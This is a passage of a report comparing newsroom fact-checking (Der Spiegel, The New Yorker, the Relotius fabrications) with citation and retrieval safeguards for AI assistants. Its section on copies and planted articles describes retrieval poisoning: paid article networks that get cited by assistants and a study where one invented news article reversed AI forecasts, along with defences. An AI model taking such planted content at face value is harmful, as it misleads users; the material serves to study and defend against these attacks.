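"Fact-checking" now often means judging claims already in circulation, as organisations such as Full Fact do. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) describes the traditional meaning as a newsroom's own procedure for verifying facts before publication. *Fact‐Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025) examines how four European news agencies (Reuters, AFP, dpa and EFE) have taken up the newer kind. An agency can therefore have a fact-checking unit without employing anyone to check its own reports.

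### Tracing a claim to its first source

Klaus Falkenberg, a checker at the German news magazine Der Spiegel, once had to verify the claim that coffee was the world's second-largest commodity market after oil. The writer had taken it from a newspaper article. Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, a collection of papers from a 2010 conference at the magazine's offices in Hamburg, describes how Falkenberg checked it.

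Der Spiegel's archive held 29 articles that made the same claim about coffee without a source. Wikipedia's entry called it a common mistake and gave a narrower version, that coffee was the second most valuable product exported by developing countries. The entry relied on a trade journal, whose author had relied on the UN's food and trade bodies and the International Coffee Organization. The UN food agency's figures put world trade in raw coffee at $13.6 billion in 2007, behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken. (The write-up ranks coffee fifth, although five products come before it.) The narrower claim had also been false for years. Coffee ranked 18th among traded commodity contracts. The magazine cut the sentence after a search that took 20 minutes and cost nothing.

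At some point a writer had probably dropped the words "developing countries", and later writers kept repeating the ranking after it was out of date. Tracing a claim back to its first source catches both errors, which an assistant would have missed if it had only found that 29 articles agreed. Tracing does not catch an error in the first source itself.

In a Columbia Journalism Review report, the journalist Craig Silverman found that many news sites did little or no basic verification. Instead, they linked to other outlets' reports, which often cited only further reports.

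### Independent confirmation

A second source guards against a mistake in the first. A writer at the German weekly Stern mentioned the industrialist Giovanni Agnelli's time in the Italian parliament and cited the Munzinger archive, a biographical reference work. The checker found that newspaper articles from the period did not mention him even as a candidate. The archive was wrong, and the member of parliament had been Agnelli's brother Umberto.

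This only works if the sources are independent. In September 2009, hoaxers used fake websites and Wikipedia entries to trick the German news agency dpa into reporting a terrorist attack that never happened. Reading more of those pages would only have made the attack look better confirmed.

Arno Nehlsen ran the checking department of the magazine GEO from 1985 to 2009. His checkers looked for another independent source for every piece of information but could not always find one because many facts came from a single scientific study and some stories had tight deadlines.

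### Quotations

Writers at The New Yorker give their notebooks, tapes and transcripts to the checking department. Peter Canby, who ran the department and its staff of 16, told the Hamburg conference that the checkers then telephone the writer's sources. They go over the substance of a quotation but do not normally read out the exact words. If a source denies making a remark, the checker can point to the notes. The source can correct factual mistakes but cannot rewrite the interview.

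Checking a quotation against the recording exposes altered or invented words, while calling the source can reveal that the reporter quoted them accurately but misunderstood them. Neither check shows whether the source was right, so Stern's checkers also verify the facts inside quotations. If an interviewee has said something plainly false, the writer has to raise it with them. Stern's sources usually approve their quotations before publication, which also helps catch misunderstandings but lets them withdraw remarks they regret.

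An assistant can't phone anyone to confirm a quotation, but it can check the wording against the published article, as a newsroom would check it against a recording. A word-for-word comparison would have shown that Perplexity had reworded Sharon Graham's remarks on pay.

### Named sources and open doubts

Naming a source tells readers who vouches for a claim and gives a checker someone to call, though it doesn't prove the claim is true. Anonymous sources need more care. At The New Yorker, five or six people know who an anonymous source is, but only the checkers among them question the source about what they told the reporter. The checkers look for a personal vendetta or political rivalry behind the story, and for a way to confirm it on the record.

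If an article says someone did something, the magazine also wants to speak with that person. When its checkers sent the Pentagon questions about an article on Iran by the reporter Seymour Hersh, an official replied that "another act of journalistic fraud" was about to take place. Canby said that the checkers went back to their sources after such letters, and that the magazine always printed at least one strong denial. The practice guards against one-sided accounts, such as Copilot's answer that presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact.

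An editor who cannot confirm a claim can cut it or tell readers that it is uncertain. Der Spiegel's rules of 1949 told staff to leave doubtful information out. A commission that later investigated fabrications at the magazine argued for more openness about uncertainty. Its final report, *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), recommended "We don't know yet" as a standard sentence. The report borrows the novelist E. M. Forster's example of a plot, in which a king dies and then the queen dies of grief. It says journalists must often report instead that the queen died "and we don't know why".

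Assistants tend to add grief that the source doesn't mention. Telling a model to express uncertainty would help only where it can detect that something is missing. Reporters likewise cannot flag a mistake they have not noticed.

### Line-by-line checking

In the most thorough check, someone who did not write the manuscript reviews all of it. Time, which began publishing in 1923, was probably the first magazine to employ professional checkers, and The New Yorker soon followed. Der Spiegel got the idea after an article placed the port of Basra on the Red Sea instead of the Persian Gulf, at a time when neither its newsroom nor its archive owned an atlas.

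A checker at Der Spiegel underlines every checkable statement, ticks the correct ones and marks corrections in red. The rules call for using better sources than the writer's where they exist. The writer and checker then agree on a final text, and the checker goes over any later changes. Helfand (2025) writes in *Vaunted* that new checkers at The New Yorker learn to underline all the facts, which turns out to mean almost every word. Helfand's article had 79 errors when he turned it in, including a bird's kidney that should have been its liver. Correcting them took about a dozen hours on the phone.

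The New Yorker's checkers mostly stay away from an article until the writer has finished it. Staff at Der Spiegel explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World’s Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) that their checkers also help writers with research early in the week, then check the articles on Thursday and Friday. Axel Pult, the department's deputy head, saw no problem with this because nobody checked their own writing. But a checker who helped choose a source may be slower to doubt it.

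The best count of a fact-checking department's corrections comes from a 2008 University of Hamburg paper, which found that checkers made 1,153 corrections in a single issue of Der Spiegel, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*. Netzwerk Recherche reports that 559 of these were errors, 400 were imprecise statements, and the rest were spelling and style. The checkers themselves judged more than 85% of the errors and imprecise statements to be relevant. Editors rejected about one in eight proposed corrections. Reporters in Tillinghast's study rejected their sources' complaints far more often, perhaps because checkers have documents to support their corrections, while sources often have only their memory.

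A separate team checks the pictures, about 250 for each issue. Between 20 and 30 need further research, and two or three, about 1% of the total, have mistakes serious enough for the magazine to replace them. One undated photograph showed Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, beside a newspaper with a football score of 3:4. The checkers found a match with that result on 15 August 1992 and then confirmed the newspaper's date in its publisher's archive.

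Line-by-line checking is good at finding wrong names, dates and figures, and distortions of a source. It is weaker on missing context, because every sentence can pass while the article as a whole misleads. Nehlsen said that a checker could verify every fact in a text and it could still be complete nonsense. GEO's checkers aimed for agreement with a source they considered reliable, rather than for truth. Schäfer, who checked science articles for Der Spiegel, describes the same dependence on reliable sources in *Wissenschaftsjournalismus und fact checking* (2011). The entailment check, the software counterpart, also depends on the reliability of its sources.

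### The Relotius case

Der Spiegel's checkers passed Claas Relotius's work for years before the magazine exposed him in December 2018. He had published about 60 articles there and won around 40 awards. Almost all of the articles were incorrect or entirely made up, according to *The Relotius Scandal* by Brigitte Fehrle, one of the three members of the commission the magazine set up afterward.

Relotius exploited the fact that a conversation nobody else heard leaves no document to check. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) reports that Clemens Höges, another member of the commission, conceded that it is difficult to verify completely "what a source told a reporter". When a claim had no support or contradicted the record, Relotius cited his own observations or files he said he had seen. He also steered the checkers towards side issues, asking for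 help with one detail and telling them not to bother with another, saying he had it from the local police.

Phone calls would have exposed some of this. Der Spiegel's checkers did not contact the people in its articles. In one article, Relotius described a militiaman on the US-Mexico border, whom he called Jaeger. His co-author, Juan Moreno, grew suspicious, travelled to Arizona and found the man in the article's photograph, whose real name was Chris Maloof. Maloof said on camera that he had never met Relotius. A checker at The New Yorker would have tried to call him before publication.

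But a determined forger can prepare for calls and emails too. Relotius registered email addresses for sources he had invented. When his editors confronted him with Moreno's videos, he showed them a doctored email from a militia leader's wife that seemed to clear him, and they took another four days to settle the matter. Moreno had a friend create an address almost identical to one Relotius had used as evidence, and sent the newsroom an absurd confirmation from it to show how easily anyone could fake such an email.

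Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute told Bangor Daily News (2018) that checking departments are good at finding inaccuracies but are not designed to catch deliberate fabrication. That is a fair defence when conversations are invented, but some of the false details contradicted material anyone could find. In 2015 a reader used a simple Google search to discredit an article about an English woman who had kept a grenade as a vase, and wrote to the magazine. The commission found no sign that anyone replied. In 2017 colleagues from the magazine's television arm found the boy from another article under a different name and in a different prison. The commission concluded that the checkers had missed errors that might have exposed Relotius.

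The department's reputation may even have protected him. The television journalists did not pursue the discrepancies, partly because they assumed the checkers had examined the article. When Moreno warned the responsible checker in November 2018, the checker replied that his job was routine verification and beyond that he had to believe the author. Two weeks later the magazine printed a cover story with passages by Relotius from the Pacific islands of Kiribati, where he had never been. Moreno had spoken to Relotius only once, by phone, and thinks this distance helped him see through the stories, according to Schuler in *Telling it like it is*.

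Since then, Der Spiegel has required reporters to document their research more fully, and a new ombudsman's office follows up on doubts about its articles. Fehrle thinks another case like this is hardly possible if staff follow the rules.

### How much checking newsrooms do

In a 2006 survey of 259 German newsrooms, only six (2%) had a department that checked articles for accuracy. Most rely on colleagues reading each other's copy. In 2005, 66% of German journalists said this always or almost always happened to their pieces. But they spent just under an hour a day on reading, editing and criticising copy, which doesn't necessarily include checking it against sources.

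Even Der Spiegel cannot fully check everything it publishes. When an online article is due in about 30 minutes, the magazine's checkers concentrate on names, dates, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources, according to Digiday. The magazine has also built an AI tool for routine checks, which was still in beta when the Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* described it.

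Reporters set similar priorities for themselves. Ivor Shapiro and colleagues asked 28 Canadian journalists to reconstruct how they had verified a particular story. Hong (2013) reports that Shapiro called verification a "discipline of compromise", in which journalists check some kinds of fact more closely than others, and names more closely than most. In *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, Barnoy and Reich (2019) compared items reporters had verified with items they had not, and found that reporters decided whether to verify mainly by weighing risks and opportunities.

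This may help explain why sources in the accuracy surveys complained far less often about wrong names than about missing information, although names are also easier to get right. Both studies depend on what journalists said afterwards, and people who know they ought to check may remember checking more than they did.

### Does checking reduce published errors?

Hardly any controlled evidence shows how much each of these checks reduces published errors. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of finished stories, but Shapiro and colleagues, quoted by Poynter (2013), found that much less work had examined how journalists try to achieve it. At the Hamburg conference, the journalist Bertram Weiß listed open questions, including what happens to an outlet's journalism when checking stops and whether writers become careless because they know a checker will review their work. If they do, Der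 Spiegel's writers would have avoided some of the 559 errors in that issue if the magazine had no checking department.

Budget cuts at American magazines provide only anecdotal evidence of how much checking reduces errors. Time cut back its checking in the 1990s, and within months its chief of reporters said there had been bad errors that the old system would have prevented. Newsweek, which had also made cuts, had to apologise for a mistake that a copy editor introduced while working on two articles at once, according to Poynter (2012). A last reading against the original manuscript would probably have caught it. Neither example shows how many errors the magazines published before the cuts.

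Even full checking does not eliminate errors. Canby estimated that The New Yorker printed one or two small mistakes in a typical issue, but he could count only the ones that someone noticed. Fact-checking organisations make mistakes too. *Beyond compliance* (2026) analysed 1,555 corrections published by members of a European network of fact-checkers.

A newsroom could test the effect of checking directly by giving a randomly chosen half of its stories to a checker, publishing all of them, and asking the sources of every story what was wrong. With about 400 replies in each group, the trial would probably detect a fall in the error rate from 50% to 40%. Editors might reasonably hesitate to leave half their stories unchecked, but most newsrooms already publish all their stories without a check by a separate person.

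An easier way to estimate how many errors a checking department misses would be to have two people check the same article independently. If the first finds 50 errors, the second finds 40, and 30 appear on both lists, the second checker has caught 60% of the errors the first one found. If the second checker caught the same share of all the errors, the article contains about 40 / 0.6, or 67. Together the two have found 60, so about seven remain. The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one checker to find are usually hard for the other, and the estimate would not include an invented conversation that neither could test.

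## Experiments on citation and retrieval safeguards

Software can imitate most of a magazine fact-checker's work, apart from phoning the people in the story. The table pairs each newsroom check with a step that a company could build into an AI assistant.

| Newsroom check | Software step | Errors it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a claim to its first source | Rank the original report above copies and treat near-identical pages as one | Mistakes that spread by copying |
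| Judge how far to trust a source | Rank pages by reliability labels | Satire, propaganda, paid promotion |
| Use the latest reporting from close to the event | Filter by date and index local-language news | Outdated or missing facts |
| Find an independent second source | Compare answers drawn from unrelated pages | A single wrong or invented article |
| Keep notes showing where each statement came from | Select passages before writing and link each sentence to the exact text | Statements with no source |
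| Compare quotations with the recording | Match quotations against the page character by character | Altered and invented quotations |
| Check every line | Split the draft into claims and run an entailment check on each | Distortions and wrong figures |
| Cut what nobody can confirm, or say that it is uncertain | Delete or rewrite failed claims, or abstain | Guesses |

Researchers have tested these safeguards more often on medical, legal and scientific text than on news. The results show whether a safeguard can work, but they are only a rough guide to how much it would help with news, where facts change much faster than in clinical guidelines.

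### Choosing sources

An answer can describe its source accurately and still mislead if the source was a poor choice. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested citations for both accuracy and choice of source. The study put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten assistants from five companies, and an AI judge compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. The judge found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page and 27.1% linked to an unsuitable kind of site, such as a personal blog for a medical question. At best, about half of the citations passed both tests.

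Assistants that chose suitable sites more often also tended to misrepresent the pages they cited more often. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable site for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable site for 30.1% and misrepresented the page in 12.3%. Models from the same company had similar results, which led Seo and colleagues to suspect that the companies' search systems were the cause. But each company also trains its own models, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of search and training. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and the researchers could open only 58% of the linked pages, so the rates for news may differ.

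A search system can favour reliable sites without any change to the language model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each page's match score by a reliability figure for its type of source, then sorting the pages again. For example, a blog post with a match score of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.5 would fall to 0.40. A health agency's page with a match score of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.9 would fall only to 0.54, and so would rank above the blog post.

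People disagree about how to set the reliability figures. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and warned that they are contested and centred on English-language outlets. If a system gave unrated outlets a low default score, it would demote many small papers in Hindi or Norwegian. Labels based on a site's type could wrongly promote sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looked like a local newspaper but existed to praise one candidate.

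Alternatively, the model can judge each page from the cues a person would use, such as who published it, how it is written and whether it refers to reputable sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of this kind of media literacy, identifies confusing reliable information with jokes or rumours as a common failure. Perplexity made this mistake when it linked to De Speld without saying that it was satire.

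The evidence for date filters and local-language indexes is indirect. A date filter would have kept the BBC's 2006 page on a vaccine trial out of Copilot's answer about bird flu. It would not have stopped ChatGPT from naming Francis as Pope, because the page ChatGPT cited already named his successor. Date filters can also do harm, since an article published today may repeat last week's death toll, and an old page may give the best explanation of an old law.

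Local-language indexes might help with Hindi, where Suzgun and colleagues found the lowest accuracy and attributed it to the search step. Researchers could test this by adding more Hindi news pages to an index, keeping the model the same and asking the same questions again. If accuracy did not rise, the cause would be something else, perhaps the search terms the model writes.

### Copies and planted articles

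An assistant that counted pages would treat the 29 articles that repeated the coffee claim as 29 confirmations. Software can group pages that share long passages or near-identical headlines, keep the earliest, and count the group as one source. Keeping the earliest page would also send more readers to the outlet that did the reporting. However, the grouping fails when each writer rewords the claim, and the earliest page in a search index may be a copy of one the index lacks.

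Some companies sell visibility in AI answers, a service known as generative engine optimisation, which relies partly on repeated copies of articles. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began *GEOHUNTER* with an order for two paid articles about a company that did not exist, then traced a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms from the accounts that published them. Many of the accounts had news-style names, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers. Articles from Bilibili reappeared under the same title on Baidu's publishing platform 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour.

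In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants the kind of shopping questions that the articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that mentioned the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share, with 18% of its cited pages coming directly from the network. ChatGPT cited no pages that the researchers could confidently trace to the network.

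One client was a bicycle brand that the network's articles ranked as the "king" of its market. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of its three answers. One of those answers cited a network article and a page on another site that shared a 2,630-character passage with the article. An entailment check would have passed this answer, because both pages supported the claim, and a rule requiring two sources would have passed it too.

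Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants merge near-identical pages and consider an account's publishing history as well as the platform it uses. Filtering articles by style would not work for long. Chinese television exposed the trade in March 2026, and the share of the network's Bilibili articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026. The study covered mostly consumer goods, so it does not show how often paid articles reach answers about the news.

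Invented news reports are harder to detect than advertising. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested AI systems that read the news to forecast events such as election results and share prices. Adding one invented article reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts it contradicted. A genuine article in the same place changed forecasts only a third as often. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models flagged the invented articles but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

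This result is poor but understandable, because the events took place after the models' training cutoffs. A model that has only the text of a report cannot phone the police station the report mentions. The German news agency dpa had the same trouble with fake websites that reported a terrorist attack in 2009, even though its journalists could make phone calls.

Forecasting systems that ran many searches picked up the invented article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% to 33% for a system that searched once. Zhang and Stadie then combined two defences. One removed passages that a model judged to be fabricated. The other made separate forecasts from different parts of the news archive and took the median, much as an editor might want independent sources to agree.

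The combination stopped simple attacks but not more determined ones. It also discarded 39% of genuine news, changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, and needed 48 calls to a model instead of one. An assistant that relies on another company's web search can't divide up the archive, because it doesn't control the search index. Unlike a forecasting system, a news assistant can attribute a report to the outlet that published it and add that no other outlet has confirmed it.

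### Citation recall and precision

The usual definitions of citation recall and citation precision come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) explains that ALCE measures recall by sentence and counts a sentence as supported only if the passages it cites entail it.

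Suppose an answer makes eight statements and has ten citations. If the citations fully support six of the statements, recall is 6/8, or 75%. If seven of the ten citations are needed for that support, precision is 7/10, or 70%. Deleting the other three citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 75%. Raising recall would require finding support for the other two statements or removing them.

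Removing bad citations has proved easier than finding missing support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) tested a second pass that revised the citations in a finished draft. Across seven models, the second pass raised precision by 9 to 28 points and recall by 0 to 13 points.

Other methods improve either citation recall or precision but worsen the other. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B added citations to its own answers with 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. When a small model trained to add citations did this instead, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%. Reporting only precision would make this look like a clear improvement. These models are much weaker than current ones, but the trade-off does not depend on their age.

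Both measures need a grader to decide whether a passage supports a statement. ALCE's automatic grader agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. It could not recognise partial support, so it often marked a useful citation as irrelevant. Partial support is common in distorted news answers. For example, the BBC article behind ChatGPT's bird flu answer supported "seven cases" and "the UK" but not "and Europe".

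Copilot's outdated answer about NATO would have counted as supported, so citation scores need an accompanying check on the age and quality of the sources.

### Selecting passages before writing

An assistant can first copy the passages that answer the question, word for word, and write only from those, instead of attaching links during or after writing. Each sentence can then link to its passage, and current browsers can open a page at a chosen passage and highlight it. If the outlet has since rewritten that passage, the highlight fails, which suggests that the story has changed.

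The best evidence for copying passages instead of summarising them comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), who studied three "deep research" systems. In these systems, several AI agents search the web and pass their notes to another agent that writes a long report. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

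In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from a single page had lost necessary context, while the agent that combined several pages into notes made a mistake in 70.8% of the sentences sampled. Summarising one page at a time was fairly safe. The agents in MS-Agent that did this made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. In one case, an agent invented a claim while searching, and the next two agents relayed it faithfully. A check that compares each agent's output only with what that agent received would catch the first agent's mistake but miss the same claim in the later agents' output. The final draft therefore has to be checked against the original pages. In AI-Q, though, the agent writing the report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of all the errors were unsupported claims, and most of the rest were missing or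 incomplete citations.

The researchers then gave AI-Q's writing agent the copied snippets instead of the notes. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to use information without a citation raised recall by about the same amount and precision to 91.0%. Each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, so the five-point gains could partly be due to chance. With either change, the citations still failed to support about 30% of the statements that needed one.

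The model matters as well as the design. TrajectoryKit divided the work similarly but used a much smaller model throughout, and 95% of the errors in its reports were unsupported claims. It often cited a page for a precise statistic that the page did not contain.

### Matching quotations

A short program can check a quotation's wording without a language model by searching the cited page for the exact text between the quotation marks. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It would have flagged both quotations that Perplexity invented about the Birmingham strike.

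Asking a language model to do the same job is riskier. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested AI checkers on legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page. In about two-thirds of wrong approvals, the model wrote that the page "expressly states" the point, or used similar words. When GPT-5 wrongly approved a hard case that included a word-for-word quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, an error that a simple text search would have caught.

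An exact match can also be too strict. A curly apostrophe in place of a straight one would make a correct quotation fail. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, uses a graded test instead:

- The quotation is identical to the text.
- It is identical once the program ignores spacing and emphasis.
- It is identical once the program also removes things like quotation marks and final punctuation.
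- It joins separate fragments, each of which appears word for word.
- At least half of the fragments appear.
- The text does not support it at all.

The dataset's creators discarded questions with quotations in the last two groups. They accepted joined fragments because their model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant sub-paragraph and left out the text between, which is a fair way to quote a statute. In news, a joined quotation can reverse a speaker's meaning. Suppose a minister says, "We will close the hospital only if the council agrees, and it has refused." A program checking the quotation "We will close the hospital ... the council agrees" would find both parts on the page. A news assistant should therefore show every gap with an ellipsis and check joined quotations for meaning.

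Matching has limits that no adjustment can remove. If an assistant translates a quotation, none of the words will match, so the program would need to compare the original and then check the translation separately. A match also confirms only that the article printed those words, and Lehrer's recordings showed that newspapers often change what people said.

If a transcript exists, the program can compare quotations with it instead. A Suncoast News article labelled AI-generated contained quotations, such as "We're not trying to silence anyone," that Russell and colleagues could not find in the transcript of a Board of Commissioners meeting. This check would have flagged them.

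Exact quotations can also give an answer more credibility than it deserves. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions from clinical guidelines, requiring them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one answer, Opus advised that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The attached quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start.

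Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that Opus had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had mostly relied on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. Longer sentences, which contain more to support, explain some of the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4, but Opus did worse at every sentence length. Telling the models that a quotation must support every point in its sentence improved most scores, by varying amounts.

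### Checking a draft claim by claim

The software version of line-by-line checking splits a draft into separate factual claims, finds a passage for each one, and runs an entailment check, which tests whether the passage alone establishes the claim. The program then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail. Each claim needs to keep its names and qualifiers, because "He resigned in March" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is, and a claim without its qualifier passes more easily than the sentence it came from.

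*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested fact-checking by several AI models on 100 short news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error, such as a wrong name, date or number. One model extracted up to ten claims from each summary. Two models from other companies judged each claim against the original article, Wikipedia and a web search, and the first model rewrote the claims that failed.

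The system raised the average factuality score only from 81 to 82 out of 100. It left all 43 correct summaries unchanged and raised the average for the 57 faulty ones from 67 to 69. On the faulty summaries, a separate measure of how strongly the text contradicted the correct version fell from 72 to 69, compared with 2 for the correct summaries. Most of the planted errors must therefore have survived. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 for the extracting and rewriting, the system made no changes.

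Human raters saw a larger improvement. Their average score for factual reliability on 50 of the summaries rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That increase seems too large for a system that altered only a small fraction of the texts. If it had altered one summary in ten, those summaries would have needed to gain an average of 3.6 points on a scale that spans only four.

The system was designed to be cautious, rewriting a claim only if the two checkers' average contradiction score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and Ni suggest lowering that threshold, which would catch more errors but alter more text. The checkers also received only the first 2,000 characters of each article, so they could confirm a later detail only if Wikipedia or the web search supplied it.

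Numbers need a stricter test than whether they appear in the source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment or measurement. A program that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. ChatGPT's figure of seven bird flu cases would also pass this kind of check, because it was on the page.

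The researchers built a rule-based program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with its label in the file. It then tries nearby made-up values to see whether they would match just as well by chance. People confirmed 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers the program approved, but it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the correct numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

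A failed check is weak evidence that a claim is false. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, people could trace 57% and 72% of the numbers that the program had not approved. Deleting all of these numbers would have removed more correct ones than wrong ones. In a news answer, heavy deletion would replace inaccuracies with omissions, which were already the most common complaint in the accuracy surveys. It makes more sense to search again for support and delete the claim only if that fails.

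Rewriting can introduce new errors, because a language model also writes the new sentence. The rewritten text needs another check, just as Der Spiegel's checkers review any changes made after their first reading.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose 10% of the claims in a draft are wrong and the checker misses 20% of wrong claims. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the writer's errors, 2% of the draft's claims will be undetected errors. But if half of the writer's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it will miss all of those and 20% of the rest, which raises the share to 10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 6%.

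A checker is probably more likely to miss a mistake when the same model wrote the text, so Xie and Ni chose checkers from other companies. But different models can still learn the same mistake from similar training data, and if they read the same wrong page, they will agree on the wrong answer. If a news agency's report contains a wrong number, an answer that repeats it would pass every entailment check against that report. Only an independent source or a correction could expose the error.

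Rule-based programs, such as the quotation matcher, avoid a language model's misunderstandings, but they can check only what their rules cover. It makes sense to use them for names, numbers and quotations, and to use language models for questions of meaning.

### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Most tests of language models reward lucky guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

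The paper proposes a scoring rule with a stated confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, which appears to be a slip.) At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

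The rule lets an editor set a higher threshold where a mistake would do more harm. The threshold might be 0.9 or higher for the deadline to fix a mail ballot, and 0.5 for the name of a film's director. The rule works only if models' confidence matches their accuracy and they act on that confidence.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models and found that they responded to the prompt's wording but barely to the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

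High abstention did not indicate good judgement either. When the models had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so a model that abstains on 91% of questions withholds most of the answers it would have got right. Without the extra line, all 12 models scored worse at *t* = 0.75 than a program that always abstained.

Larger models do better. According to Moon, four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored below a program that never answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, given no threshold, declined to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That would be the right policy under the scoring rule if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.63 points.

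A company can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the chance that each answer is correct and withholding those that fall short. When Moon tried this at *t* = 0.5, it clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction if the estimates had been adjusted on the same questions. At *t* = 0.75, with estimates adjusted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it did worse. A filter tuned on last year's news would have the same problem with this year's.

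An assistant can also answer a news question in part, giving what it has confirmed and noting, for example, that the cause is still unknown. The scoring rule applies to each reply as a whole, but a company could apply it to each claim instead, which would reward leaving out doubtful ones.

### Cost and delay

Xie and Ni's system took about 60 seconds per summary, and the summaries were short. With two checkers and up to three rounds, a draft with ten claims could need 60 judgements, not counting searches and rewrites. Running the judgements at the same time would cut the delay but not the amount of computation. A magazine's checkers can easily wait a minute, but that is a long time for someone asking a chatbot who won a match.

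Newsrooms short of time check the riskiest details first, and an assistant could do the same. Matching quotations to their sources takes little enough computation to do in every answer. The assistant could limit claim-by-claim checks to numbers, accusations against named people, and subjects such as voting and health, though it might skip claims that needed checking.

Companies could also save money by reusing answers. Thousands of people may ask about the same earthquake on the same day, so a company could check one answer thoroughly and show it to all of them. It would need to repeat the check whenever the sources changed, so that people asking in the evening didn't get the morning's death toll.

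## Case reports of AI news products that news organisations built or challenged

Researchers tested those safeguards under controlled conditions, while products released to the public show what can go wrong when a company uses only some of them. In three well-documented cases, the sources were narrow and mostly reliable. Apple's phones summarised publishers' own alerts, the ChatEurope chatbot searched a closed collection of articles, and The Washington Post's podcasts drew on the Post's reporting. The evidence comes from complaints, leaked documents and the makers' own accounts, so it is more useful for explaining how errors arose than for estimating how often they occurred.

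### Apple's summaries of news alerts

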